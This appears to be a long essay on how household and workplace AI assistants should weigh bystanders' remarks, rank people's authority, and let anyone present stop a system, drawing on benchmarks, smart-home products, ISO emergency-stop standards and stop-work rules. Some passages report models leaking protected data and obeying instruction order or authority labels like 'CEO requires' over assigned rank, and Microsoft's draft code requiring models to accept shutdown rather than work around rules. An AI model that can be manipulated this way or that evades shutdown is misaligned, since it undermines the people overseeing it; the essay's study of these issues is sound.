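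Xiong and colleagues also played an unrelated remark while the assistant was answering. Among the models they could test this way in English, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, still meeting the scoring criteria in 86.5% of cases, and Qwen3-Omni did worst, at 43.6%. They acknowledge that all these remarks were irrelevant. A model could therefore do well by ignoring everybody, and we couldn't tell from the test whether it would also ignore a useful warning.

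The model has to work out what to do with what several people have said, as well as recognise who is speaking. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups whose members had their own goals and permissions. The best systems satisfied everybody's requirements in 62% of sessions without software tools and 65% with them. The researchers then helped the strongest open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, by removing overlapping speech, labelling each speaker and addressee, and stating what each person wanted. Its success rate rose only from 19% to 31%.

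Sometimes the bystander's information makes an answer unnecessary. If the father asks what time the pharmacy closes and his daughter tells him, the assistant should stop talking rather than make him a proposal or answer as if she hadn't spoken. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Duplex-MPE*, tested this with eight open full-duplex systems by having a person answer the question or call off the request while the assistant was replying. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stopped within two seconds and stayed quiet in 56% of the scored cases. Voila did so in about 90%, but less than 2% of its answers to requests elsewhere in the test were correct.

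### Whether people like the result

Lee and colleagues asked 100 online participants to judge four scenarios each. The participants were satisfied with 65% of the reference answers and 66% of the trained model's answers. In a separate comparison, 40 people gave 200 ratings. They preferred the trained model in 60.5% of the ratings and the untrained model in 28%, and the rest were ties.

The satisfaction question began "If you were the user", so every participant answered from the user's perspective, not that of the bystander whose remark the assistant repeated, questioned or ignored. A daughter might be annoyed if the assistant asked her father whether to believe her, but the survey couldn't measure that. Rating a few scenes is also very different from living with an assistant that asks for confirmation several times an evening.

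The study doesn't show whether users prefer this approach to one that answers only to them. The comparison was an untrained model that usually treated the two speakers as one, which hardly anyone would want. A fairer comparison would have been a model that recognised the bystander and always ignored her, but the study didn't include one.

### When the bystander objects to the goal

The definition of "actionable" works well when the user and the bystander want the same thing. Suppose instead that the father asks the assistant to add a bottle of whisky to his grocery order, and his daughter says, "Please don't, Dad. You promised." By that definition, her objection is ignorable because it doesn't help him get the whisky, and the assistant should confirm the order as though she hadn't spoken.

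In one of the 26 scenarios, "veto with justification", a bystander does reject the user's request. A user sets an alarm for 6 a.m., and somebody tells him to sleep in because tomorrow is a holiday. This case is easy because he probably wanted the alarm for work and would be glad of the reminder. The whisky case is harder because the father already knows what he promised.

A developer could define the father's objective broadly enough to include his health, which would make his daughter's objection useful information. But the assistant would have to decide which of his aims matter most, and a controlling relative could object to almost anything by claiming to protect his real interests. Even if he kept the final say, it would be humiliating to live with an assistant that asked "Are you sure?" whenever somebody disapproved.

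A more modest rule would have the assistant check with the user when a bystander objects to something hard to undo, without judging who is right. The father can remove whisky from a grocery order before it ships, so the assistant could add it without comment. If he asked it to send his savings to a man who had just phoned about a computer virus, a question would take him a few seconds to answer and might save the money. He would still make the decision, and he would have time to listen to her.

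This view doesn't help when a bystander is defending her own interests. Suppose a father asks the assistant to send relatives a photo of his daughter in hospital, and she says "Don't send that one". Her objection does nothing for his task, however broadly a developer defines it. She is objecting because the photo is of her, and the view can't account for this if her words matter only for their use to him. Supporters could add a separate duty to avoid harming other people, but her objection would then count for her own sake and not as information for his task.

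### Agents that listen in the background

Some designers apply the same idea to conversations not addressed to the machine. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) describes agents that listen to people talking to each other and help without joining in. If a family agrees over dinner to go hiking, such an agent might prepare a weather forecast and some trail suggestions for later. People see only its suggestions and the results of its actions, such as a new calendar entry, not its written reasoning.

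Some of these agents listen all the time, while others wait for a button press, start under set conditions such as a scheduled meeting, or analyse a recording afterwards. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which agents that waited for the user were activated one-fifth as often as agents that were always on. Waiting for the user would reduce unwanted suggestions, but it is a poor way to catch mistakes because people don't ask for help with errors they haven't noticed.

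Some of the agents are read-only and might look up the family calendar, while others are read-write and might add an appointment to it. Zhu and Callison-Burch recommend suggestions that people can check at a glance, dismiss easily and edit, and actions that they can undo. A kitchen assistant could follow most of these recommendations by showing "Someone says you've already had these" on a screen instead of asking aloud. Nobody can undo swallowing a tablet, so the assistant has to show the message before it advises the user.

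Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, built an agent that joins a video meeting and speaks to the group, using a document that the participants have shared in advance. One part of the system looks for statements that contradict the document and for questions that the document could answer. Another checks whether the participants have already dealt with the problem. Jarvis speaks only if the problem persists over several turns, and it must base what it says on specific sentences in the document.

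In simulated meetings, Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of cases where the group had corrected its own mistake or answered its own question. It spoke up for 91% of unanswered questions and other gaps, and for 77% of uncorrected errors. In live meetings with 23 people, 163 of its 164 interventions contained correct or partly correct information. Participants preferred a version that raised its hand before speaking over one that spoke directly, and 21 of the 23 wanted to see the source on screen.

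Jarvis reverses bystander oversight by having the machine check the people. But its test for whether somebody has already corrected a mistake would be valuable in a kitchen, where the assistant should hold back once one person has made the correction. Its method of checking against a document would be harder to transfer. The father's tablets are due according to his medication schedule, and the only evidence that he has taken them is his daughter's memory. Jarvis had similar trouble with errors that involved facts from other documents. It couldn't check them and stayed silent, which largely explains why it caught fewer errors than gaps.

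Listening in the background also makes consent harder, because the agent has to process everyone's speech to find the few remarks that matter. Zhu and Callison-Burch recommend telling everyone when an agent is recording, encrypting what it stores and letting users choose to process speech on the device. They consider group consent an unsolved problem. Most current systems either require everyone's agreement or record by default and assume that people who object will stay away, which is difficult for someone who lives in the house.

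## The view that authority should follow each person's role

People who think authority should follow roles want an assistant to give the final say to whoever is in charge, even if someone else spoke first. Suppose a six-year-old girl asks a smart speaker to unlock the front door and her mother calls out, "No, leave it locked." Under the previous view, a bystander's words are only information and the primary user always has the final say, so the assistant would mention the objection and ask the girl what she wanted to do. People who think authority should follow roles find this absurd. They believe the mother is in charge of the door, so the assistant should treat her as a principal who ranks above her daughter.

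They make the same argument about some adults. A carer who keeps an older man's medication schedule knows which tablets his doctor changed last week. A manager is responsible for what a shared office assistant sends to clients, so she should be able to hold back an email that a trainee has dictated.

### How a ranking works

Suppose a twelve-year-old boy tells the assistant, "Keep the console on until ten, set my alarm for seven and put crisps on the shopping list." His mother calls from the stairs, "Console off at nine." A system that ranks people would handle this in five steps.

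1. It identifies the speakers by matching each voice to a profile. If it mistakes the boy for his mother, he gets her powers.
2. It looks up each person's role and permissions. The boy can set his own alarms and add to the shopping list, and his mother decides how long the console stays on.
3. It compares the requests and finds one conflict, between nine o'clock and ten.
4. It applies the ranking, so nine o'clock wins.
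5. It carries out whatever is still compatible. The console goes off at nine, the alarm is on for seven and crisps are on the list.

A cruder system would drop all three of the boy's requests because his mother had overruled one of them. A system could also correctly decide that the mother's instruction takes priority but then leave the console on. Choosing the right instruction and carrying it out are separate abilities, and researchers have measured both.

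### Choosing an instruction and carrying it out

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on simulated workplaces. Each simulated employee had a job and an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 10 for the top executives. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue and blog about it.

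The researchers tested how the model chooses between instructions by giving it 304 scenarios with two to ten people and asking which instructions it would accept. They scored the answers with F1, which falls if the model accepts too much or refuses too much. F1 is twice the number of correctly accepted instructions, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept three instructions, but accepts two of those and one wrong one, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 67%.

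Another 1,298 scenarios tested whether the model could carry out instructions. Software could check each reply, for example against a limit of 100 words. The prompt told the model to satisfy everybody where possible and to put the higher authority first when instructions conflicted.

| Model | Choosing instructions (F1, %) | Carrying them out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
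| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.8 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 68.2 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |

The best models were good at both choosing which instructions to follow and carrying them out. Qwen3 4B was much better at choosing, while Grok 3 Mini and GPT-5.2 were much better at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.2 accepted only 46% of the instructions it should have, so in the console example it might well have left out the crisps. The two columns come from different scenarios, so the gap between them doesn't show how often a model chose correctly but then failed to carry out the instruction.

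Nearly every model was worse at carrying out people's requests when the requests conflicted than when they were compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

Families often give authority to someone whose title doesn't suggest it, such as a daughter who manages her father's medicines. Yang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on four models. They gave the most junior job title the highest authority and stated that authority followed ownership of the task. Three models were unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 6.7 percentage points, which suggests that it partly relied on its own assumptions about seniority.

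In a separate test, the model had to guard a resource, such as a salary database, and was given a list of the people allowed to see it. When several people made requests, GPT-5.2 gave authorised users what they asked for in only 60% of cases, compared with 99.5% when the others were removed. It leaked protected details in about a third of episodes when an unauthorised user was alone with it, but never when authorised users were present. A model's behaviour towards one person can therefore depend heavily on who else is speaking, even when that person's permissions stay the same.

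### Enforcing the ranking outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) argue in *Harness-MU* that a language model shouldn't be responsible for enforcing ranks. They built software around the model that divides the work into four parts. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, fixes everyone's permissions before the model runs, so nobody can gain a higher rank by persuading the model. The Mediator, a language model, plans how to treat each person. If a lower-ranked person's request is compatible with the top-ranked person's, the plan marks it "partial_follow". Otherwise, the plan defers the request. A separate Worker then writes each person's reply without seeing the others' conversations, and a ComplianceChecker, also ordinary code, inspects the replies.

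Fan and colleagues tested this on Yang and colleagues' scenarios for carrying out instructions and compared it with the original single-model setup.

| Model | Compatible requests, original (%) | Compatible requests, Harness-MU (%) | Conflict, original (%) | Conflict, Harness-MU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.2 | 98.2 | 87.0 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 91.4 | 98.1 | 85.1 | 95.8 |
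| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4 | 96.1 | 58.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.2 | 91.2 | 30.9 | 78.1 |

These figures measure only how well the models carry out a ranking, not how well they choose one. Harness-MU receives the ranking fixed, and the researchers didn't run the separate test of choosing. The ComplianceChecker also had an advantage, because it used the same checks as the scoring and sent failed replies back for revision. In conflicts, these revisions accounted for nearly half of DeepSeek's improvement and more than half of Qwen's. They mattered much less for GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 71.6% before any revision.

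In the conflict scenarios, only the top-ranked people's instructions counted towards the score, so we know that the mother would usually get her way, but not whether the boy would get his alarm and crisps. This matters because a ranking is much easier to live with if it overrules people only when necessary.

Harness-MU also scored 100% for privacy with all four models, compared with 92.6% to 100% for the original setup. The ComplianceChecker blocks a reply to an unauthorised person if it contains a listed secret, and the scoring looked for the same listed secrets, so both would miss "his blood thinner" if only "warfarin" were listed. More fundamentally, the design depends on sending each person a private reply, whereas a kitchen speaker gives one answer that everyone in the room hears.

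### When order and wording beat rank

Ranking people in a settings menu does little if the model then follows whoever spoke first. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) tested what determines which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict. AI agents wrote the 1,080 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. In each scenario, no reply could satisfy every instruction, for example because five instructions each required a different style for the same data field. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed its position, the chat role that carried it (such as "system" or "user"), and the text label naming its source.

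The tests covered 14 open-weight models, most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 combinations. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won between 72% and 95% of the time. When each line had its own message, the first won between 23% and 63% of the time, and the later message usually won in 16 of the 26 combinations.

In a kitchen, this would have the strange result that who was in charge depended on a pause. If the mother spoke so soon after her son that the system put both their words into one message, these models would tend to favour him, but many of them would favour her if she waited a second and her words became a new message.

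Training can make rank matter more. The Qwen 3 models followed a policy placed first in the system message, which is supposed to have the highest rank, in just 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models to respect the ranking, and they followed the policy in 63% and 76% of conflicts. Even so, when the task was to use a tool or write a file, the policy did worse in the system message than the same words did in a user message labelled as the operator's policy, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations. The system message also contained the tool descriptions, so the role itself may not be the cause.

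Laddha and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "CEO requires" influenced models more than the system role did. The household equivalent is a child saying "Mum said I could".

It helped to state the ranking explicitly, by giving every instruction a priority number and explaining in the prompt that the lowest number takes precedence. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen 3.5 model then followed the rule in 95% of the cases where it acted on one of the instructions, compared with 76% with reasoning off. If replies that followed neither instruction also count as failures, no model reliably reached 95%, even with only two priority levels.

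The models also rarely mentioned the conflict, doing so in at most 3% of replies. A boy whose console went off at nine wouldn't learn why, and he might ask again.

The study used typed instructions from operators, users, tools and saved notes, and tested only open-weight models, so it doesn't measure how often a leading commercial assistant would mix up members of a family. But its results show that a product has to attach an explicit rank to each person's words and test that the model respects it, because the model may otherwise decide whom to obey by the order of the instructions.

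### What household assistants offer

Amazon, Google and Apple already let households give people different powers. Their help pages from 2026 describe these mostly as permissions to use or change things, and don't explain how an assistant should choose between two people who disagree aloud.

Google's Home app has two access levels, Admin and Member. Admins can add and remove devices and people, while Members have basic control of the devices. An Admin can also give a Member access to settings or to activity such as camera history. Accounts for children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, start as Members with both permissions off. Voice Match recognises enrolled speakers and can give them their own results.

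An Alexa account owner can invite other adults, who can then manage Echo speakers, smart home devices and voice purchasing, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. Children's profiles can't receive these invitations. Each person can register a voice ID, which Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* presents as a way to get personal content. The voice ID doesn't give one adult priority over another.

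Alexa's rules for children come closest to a real ranking. Parents can manage a child's calls, add-ons and smart home controls through a dashboard, and Amazon's *Discover entertainment and education parents can trust with Alexa* explains that voice shopping is off for recognised child profiles. This protection works only if Alexa recognises the child. In Tom's Guide's *My kids bought Extreme Fart Extension for Alexa*, a parent in an office at the back of the house overheard, as a bystander would, Alexa+ announce that it had ordered the add-on. By then it was too late to stop the order.

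Apple's *Share control of your home* distinguishes between a home's owner, Residents and Guests. Residents can control every accessory at any time, while Guests can operate only chosen locks, doors and other security devices, on a set schedule and only while they are at the home. The owner can let other people add and remove accessories and users, but only the owner can add a HomePod, Apple's smart speaker.

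### The person who installs the system

In all three products, the ranking starts with whoever sets up the account. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad (2017), in *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices*, observed that most devices at the time gave a person either complete access or none. *KRATOS* (2019), which proposed finer access control for homes, found the same all-or-nothing choice on most platforms. Today's roles are an improvement, but the installer still assigns them.

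Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who add new functions to a smart home "pilot users" and everyone else "passenger users". The pilots often end up with more control than the rest of the household, sometimes without anyone intending it. In *Control in Context* (2026), a study of smart-home users by Ali Zaidi, Anna Karanika and colleagues, one participant said that his wife couldn't change routines he had added in one manufacturer's app.

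Skill with gadgets is a poor reason to give someone authority over other people. A teenager who installs the speaker may become the owner of a system meant to help his parents supervise him. After a separation, a partner who has moved out may still be an Admin with access to the cameras. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) describes research in which smart homes reproduced a household's existing balance of power, such as that between parent and child. In that research, people who hadn't set up the system depended on the knowledge and control of those who had.

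Most family rules are loose. A parent who bans the console after nine may let it run late on a birthday, and a child can argue for an exception. Supporters could argue that a written ranking at least makes a family's existing hierarchy visible, but it leaves out this flexibility. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), a paper on smart home security, relays a concern that these systems impose formal models of control and roles on family life. It also mentions siblings who lock each other out of their media accounts as a punishment, which suggests that people will use whatever powers a system gives them.

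### Four hard cases

Suppose one parent tells the assistant to set the heating to 21 degrees and the other says 18. Ranking them equally doesn't help the assistant choose. In the mathematics behind Harness-MU, a valid reply must satisfy every core goal of everyone at the top rank, so if two people at that rank have contradictory core goals, no reply is valid. The assistant could leave the heating as it is and ask the parents to agree, which is reasonable when nothing is urgent, although it favours whichever parent set it last. Google lets a home have two Admins, but each can remove the other, so one parent could lock the other out of the app during a dispute.

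A babysitter needs authority over a few things for one evening. She should be able to turn off the television at bedtime, but she has no reason to see last week's camera footage. Apple's scheduled access for Guests suits this kind of role, but it covers only locks, doors and similar devices. If the parents forget to give her a role, a strict ranking would put their ten-year-old above her because the child has a profile and she doesn't.

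The carer is the hardest case for this view because supporters base her authority on what she knows. Knowledge is a good reason to listen to someone, but it doesn't entitle them to decide for a competent adult. The father in the kitchen can refuse his tablets even if his daughter keeps the schedule and is right about every dose. If the system ranked her above him, she could cancel his reminders, lock the pill dispenser or stop the assistant from answering his questions about his own treatment.

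A better arrangement would let the daughter correct the record and interrupt a mistaken answer, while her father decides what he takes. He could give her more control and take it back later. If he loses the capacity to make some decisions, somebody may need legal authority to make them for him. An assistant can't tell from a few confused questions at breakfast whether he has lost that capacity, and it shouldn't try. Whether carers would use these powers well is a separate question.

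A guest with no profile may also know something important. A neighbour who has just watched the father take his tablets knows what the daughter would have known in her place. If the assistant ignores the neighbour because she has no role, he might take a second dose. Roles can therefore settle whose instructions to follow once the assistant has heard everybody, but they can't replace the rule that anyone's words may be useful information.

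Current products don't treat guests consistently. According to Google's *Control your privacy on your shared devices with Guest Mode*, anyone in the home can use their voice to turn Google Assistant's Guest Mode, a privacy setting for shared speakers, on or off. A visitor with no role can therefore change how the speaker handles the host's data.

### Ranking by subject

Most of these difficulties come from giving each person a single rank for everything. The alternative is to let authority depend on the subject. The father would decide about his medicines, his daughter about photos of her in hospital, and the parents about bedtime. The daughter's "Don't send that one" would then count as an instruction about her own picture, whereas the previous view could treat it only as information for her father's task.

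Parts of this approach already exist. A child whom Alexa recognises can't shop by voice, but Amazon notes that the child may be able to call emergency services if the household has enabled such calls. Yang and colleagues' test of protected resources also divides authority by subject, giving each resource its own list of authorised people regardless of seniority.

Subjects can overlap in a single request, though. "Turn off all his reminders" covers both birthdays and blood pressure tablets. *On the Principle of Accountability* describes research in which people's decisions about access depended on more than the type of file and who wanted it, so even a complete table of people and subjects would miss some of what families care about. Few households would fill in such a table anyway, since few smart speaker owners use the voice profiles they already have.

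A product could start with a few subjects where mistakes can be serious, such as health, money, door locks and private information, and leave everything else to whoever is speaking. Each competent adult would begin with authority over their own health and data, even if someone else owned the account, and only that adult could delegate it. Parents would hold this authority for young children and hand over more of it as the children grew up.

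Yang and colleagues similarly argue that real systems should derive authority from explicit policies about ownership, delegation and consent. They describe their fixed hierarchy as a benchmark setting, not a recommendation. They also want people to be able to contest an assistant's decision. To do that, the father in the kitchen would need to know that somebody had overruled him and who it was, so the assistant would have to tell him at the time, not just log it in an app on his daughter's phone.

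## The view that anyone present may stop a system but not direct it

A neighbour with no role in the household may notice that the father is about to take his tablets twice. Some people think she should be able to silence the kitchen assistant by calling out "Stop!", even if it has never heard her voice. They think his daughter or six-year-old grandson should be able to do the same, but that none of them should be able to tell the assistant what to do next unless they have authority over his medicines.

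This view depends on the claim that stopping a system usually requires less trust than directing it. Someone who can direct an assistant can use all its powers, such as ordering goods or unlocking the door, while someone who can only stop it can at most deprive the user of its help for a while. If the stop was a mistake, the user loses a few seconds and tells the assistant to carry on, but a mistaken instruction could send an email that nobody can take back. Strangers also have little to gain from a stop. An advertiser, for example, would have little reason to make an ad that only silenced the speakers in viewers' homes.

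Bystanders may also have their own reasons to stop a machine. A visitor should be able to halt a robot that is about to roll over her foot, whatever her rank in the household and whether or not stopping it helps the owner. The view is less helpful to the daughter who says "Don't send that one" about her hospital photo. Her father would have to wait and hear her out, but he could then send it anyway unless she also had authority over pictures of herself.

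Some requests sound like stops but are instructions. "Cancel his evening reminder" changes what happens later, so it requires authority to direct the system. A workable definition is that a stop request halts what the system is doing now, leaves settings and records unchanged, and stays in effect until someone with that authority tells the system to continue.

### Emergency stops on machines

Factories have used this arrangement for decades. *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires that a person be able to trigger a machine's emergency stop with a single action. The stop must work at all times and override the machine's other functions. Manufacturers must also design it so that people can decide to press it without "the consideration of the resultant effects". They have to make stopping safe in advance, because the person at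 the button may be frightened and know little about the machine.

The first edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), which later editions have replaced, was more explicit about who might press a stop device. It required these devices at every control station and wherever else people might need one, and each had to be easy to use for "the operator and others who may need to operate it".

Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping. Under the 2015 edition, start commands have no effect until somebody resets the stop by hand, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The 1996 edition also required that, if people had pressed several stop buttons, all of them be reset first. Some machines have a long wire that people can pull to stop them. If the whole wire wasn't visible from the reset point, ISO advised inspecting its full length to find out why someone had pulled it. By the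 same logic, the kitchen assistant shouldn't resume just because the room has gone quiet, and the father should find out why his daughter shouted before he restarts it.

The 2015 edition also uses the term "span of control" for the section of machinery that a particular button stops. A spoken stop needs a similar limit. When the daughter interrupts advice about tablets, the assistant should stop giving the advice but keep the oven timer running.

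ISO forbids manufacturers to use an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. A company that sold a medication assistant therefore couldn't cite this precedent to justify skipping its own checks on the grounds that relatives would probably catch the assistant's mistakes. The comparison between an emergency stop button and a spoken command is also imperfect, because a person has to reach a button, while a voice can carry through a wall or come from a television.

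### Robots in the home

The rules for care robots are less clear about bystanders. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) covers robots that fetch things, help people move, or carry people, but not medical devices or toys. It defines the operator as the person designated to change the robot's settings and to start, monitor and stop it. A "user" can be the operator or the person who benefits from the robot.

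The daughter could therefore be the operator of a robot that lifts her father out of his chair, while he was only its beneficiary. He should clearly still be able to stop a machine that is holding his arm. The definition gives the operator a job but doesn't forbid others to press a stop button, and the standard includes ISO's emergency-stop rules among its required references.

The same standard describes a way to stop a robot without saying anything. A robot can have a "protective stop space" around it, and it halts in an orderly way when its sensors detect a person, a domestic animal or property it has to protect inside that space. Depending on the robot's intended use, a cat could stop it. The robot doesn't need to identify the cat's owner, because it only has to avoid hitting the cat. A shout is harder to interpret, but for the same reason the robot doesn't need to check whether the person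 shouting has authority over it.

ISO's revised standard, *Robotics*, extends the rules to service robots in commercial as well as personal use. It had reached its final draft by June 2026.

Makers of home robots have mostly provided buttons that anyone nearby can press. When Amazon announced Astro, a small wheeled robot, in September 2021, it said that one button would turn off the microphones, cameras and motion. On many of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners, pressing the "Clean" button pauses the robot and pressing it again restarts it. This is convenient, but it doesn't limit bystanders to stopping the robot, since a toddler who can pause it can also restart it.

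As robots take on more of the housework, they will need clearer rules about who may stop them and who may direct them. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot. It said buyers could schedule sessions in which an employee would remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do. The owner therefore controls who may direct the robot. A guest in the robot's way also needs to be able to stop it, and she may not know whether software or a remote operator is moving its arms.

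### Stop-work rules

Some workplaces let people stop a job as well as a machine. In 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US regulator for offshore oil and gas adopted a rule on "stop work authority" (30 CFR 250.1930). Operators must give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over.

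A junior contractor can therefore halt a job that she couldn't start or redesign. This is the closest precedent for letting the daughter stop the assistant, but it covers only employees and contractors whom the operator has trained, not passing strangers.

Other workplace rules are narrower. The International Labour Organization's Occupational Safety and Health Convention of 1981 protects workers who leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their own life or health in imminent and serious danger, but it doesn't let them stop other people's work.

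Toyota's assembly lines use a more gradual system. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Because a false alarm causes little disruption, workers can pull the cord when they only suspect a problem.

### When a pause is worth it

A simple calculation shows how sure an assistant should be before it pauses. Let p be the chance that an interjection flags a real problem, L the loss that a pause would avoid, and c the cost of a needless pause. The assistant should pause when the expected loss avoided is greater than the expected cost of pausing for nothing:

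p × L > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (L + c) > c, so it should pause when:

p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a double dose would be 50 times as bad as a needless pause, so c is 1 and L is 50. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%. If the assistant were reading out a recipe and a mistake would be no worse than a needless pause, L would be 1 and the threshold would be 50%. These numbers and those in the table are only illustrations.

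| Response to the interjection | c | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advice about tablets | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Pause a recipe | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Cancel the evening dose | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Stop a lifting robot that lets go when it stops | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Stop a lifting robot that holds still when it stops | 1 | 5 | 17% |

Suppose the assistant doesn't recognise the daughter's voice and thinks there is only a 10% chance that her shout points to a real mistake. That is well above the 2% needed to justify a pause, so the assistant should stop telling her father to take the tablets. But it is below the 29% needed to justify a change of plan, so the assistant shouldn't cancel the dose, which he may still need.

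The formula holds only if pausing always prevents the loss. If pausing prevents it with probability q, the threshold becomes c / (c + qL). With the tablet numbers and a q of 0.1, the threshold rises from 2% to about 17%. If q is zero because the father has already swallowed the tablets, pausing the advice is pointless, and the assistant should instead tell him whom to call. ISO similarly exempts machines from its emergency-stop rules if stopping them wouldn't reduce the risk.

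A low threshold also allows many false alarms. If every interjection had just over a 2% chance of being right, the assistant would pause needlessly almost 50 times for each mistake it caught. Most families would switch the feature off long before then. The harm done by a needless pause, c, therefore depends on how many came before it. If the father became so fed up that c rose to 5, the threshold would rise to 9%.

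The hardest part is estimating the probability that a command is meant for the system. A shout of "Stop!" while the assistant is giving medical advice is probably about the advice, but it could be aimed at the dog. Supporters of this view can accept more mistaken responses to such shouts than people who want bystanders to give orders, as long as pauses are short and cause little disruption.

### When stopping does harm

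The rule that anyone may stop a system but not direct it fails when stopping is itself dangerous. A visitor might see the father's arm caught while a robot is lifting him out of the bath, and shout "Stop!" If the robot lets go, he falls. A two-legged robot may also collapse if it loses power, because it has to keep moving its joints to balance.

ISO's 1996 rules required an emergency stop to remove power from the parts that move the machine, either immediately or after a controlled halt. The 2015 edition requires the machine to stop without creating new hazards, and notes that equipment such as brakes may need to keep working. For the robot in the bathroom, the best reply to this objection is to make "stop" mean a safe holding state, in which the robot stops lifting but continues to support him. In the table, this reduces the harm of a needless stop from 50 to 1 and the threshold from 91%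 to 17%.

A robot stopped while helping an older man out of a bath can hold still safely only for a while, because its battery may run down and he can't stay half out of the bath for long. It may have to lower him onto a seat, which the visitor who stopped it could mistake for disobedience unless the robot announced what it was doing. ISO points out in its 2014 standard that people using some powered walking aids can end the assistance by letting go. Someone strapped into a powered exoskeleton can't do that, so its designers have to plan the safe stop beforehand.

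Now suppose the father has fallen and the assistant is calling an ambulance. A frightened grandson shouts "Stop it!" because the loud voice upsets him. A short pause could do far more harm than it prevents, and ending the call could kill his grandfather. Under the emergency-stop standard, a stop must not interfere with protective functions such as freeing trapped people or putting out fires. An assistant could apply the same principle by lowering its voice while keeping the line open. The emergency operator could then hear the room and decide whether the call was a mistake.

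A speech aid is different because pausing it silences a person, so it should not obey a bystander's voice. Some disabled people select words with their eyes or a switch, and a device speaks them. If a colleague says "Stop" while the device is speaking, she is interrupting its user, and he should decide whether to give way, as anyone else in the conversation would. Letting him resume afterwards isn't enough, because pressing "continue" may take him several seconds and the conversation may have moved on.

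### Pranks and abuse

A child who discovers that "Stop!" silences the assistant will probably say it again. A controlling partner could use the same power to prevent someone from getting help or information. Even if each pause is brief, repeated pauses could make the assistant useless.

Accepting stops only from approved voices would reduce unwanted stops, but it would also block a neighbour with a real warning. Machinery designers face a similar choice when they put a collar around a stop button to prevent accidental presses. In a paper on the 2006 Machinery Directive, the European Commission said that a collar must not make the button harder to reach. It considered a full collar unacceptable in principle, though a manufacturer might show by testing that a particular one was suitable. A voice check that delayed or rejected strangers would be equivalent to a full collar.

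A better first response is to let the user resume. The assistant would pause and ask the father whether to continue. Once he said yes, it would ignore further stops about the same answer unless they contained new information. Repeating "Stop!" would then have no effect, but "Stop, those are Mum's tablets!" would still pause the assistant. It would need to understand some of what people say, but not to identify every voice. A family could also turn off spoken stops for harmless tasks such as playing music, where a prank is more likely than an emergency.

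Letting the user restart the assistant after someone else stops it works much less well against an abuser, because the victim may be too afraid to tell it to continue. Asking "Shall I go on telling you about the women's shelter?" would also reveal what she had been asking about. The assistant should stay quiet about the subject and leave her a private way to return to it later. The abuser may also own the account, in which case a rule about strangers' voices won't protect her.

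Someone in the room can often unplug a speaker or take away a phone, so a spoken stop gives a determined abuser only a little extra power. But it makes interference easier and less conspicuous, and it works from the next room. Designers should count that as a disadvantage, particularly for tasks that people do in private.

### Microsoft's authorised people

Microsoft's recent proposals focus instead on ensuring that the people responsible for an AI system can always halt it. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control and is meant to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept shutdown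 and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

The following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more specific about who should have this power. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that companies using advanced models should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. His "emergency brake" would let an authorised person halt a model at any point, even halfway through a job.

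It makes sense for a company to restrict who can stop a system. A model might be paying thousands of suppliers or running part of a hospital's computer system, so a needless shutdown could be very expensive. If anyone could trigger one over the internet, attackers would use shutdowns to demand ransom. The kitchen assistant is usually just answering one person's question, and only people within earshot can interrupt it. In the formula, c is therefore large in the company and small in the kitchen.

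The two approaches can also work together. Nadella's rule guarantees that an authorised person can stop the model, but a company can still let others pause it. A receptionist who hears an AI agent reading a patient's details to the wrong caller should be able to interrupt the call, even if only a manager can shut the agent down.

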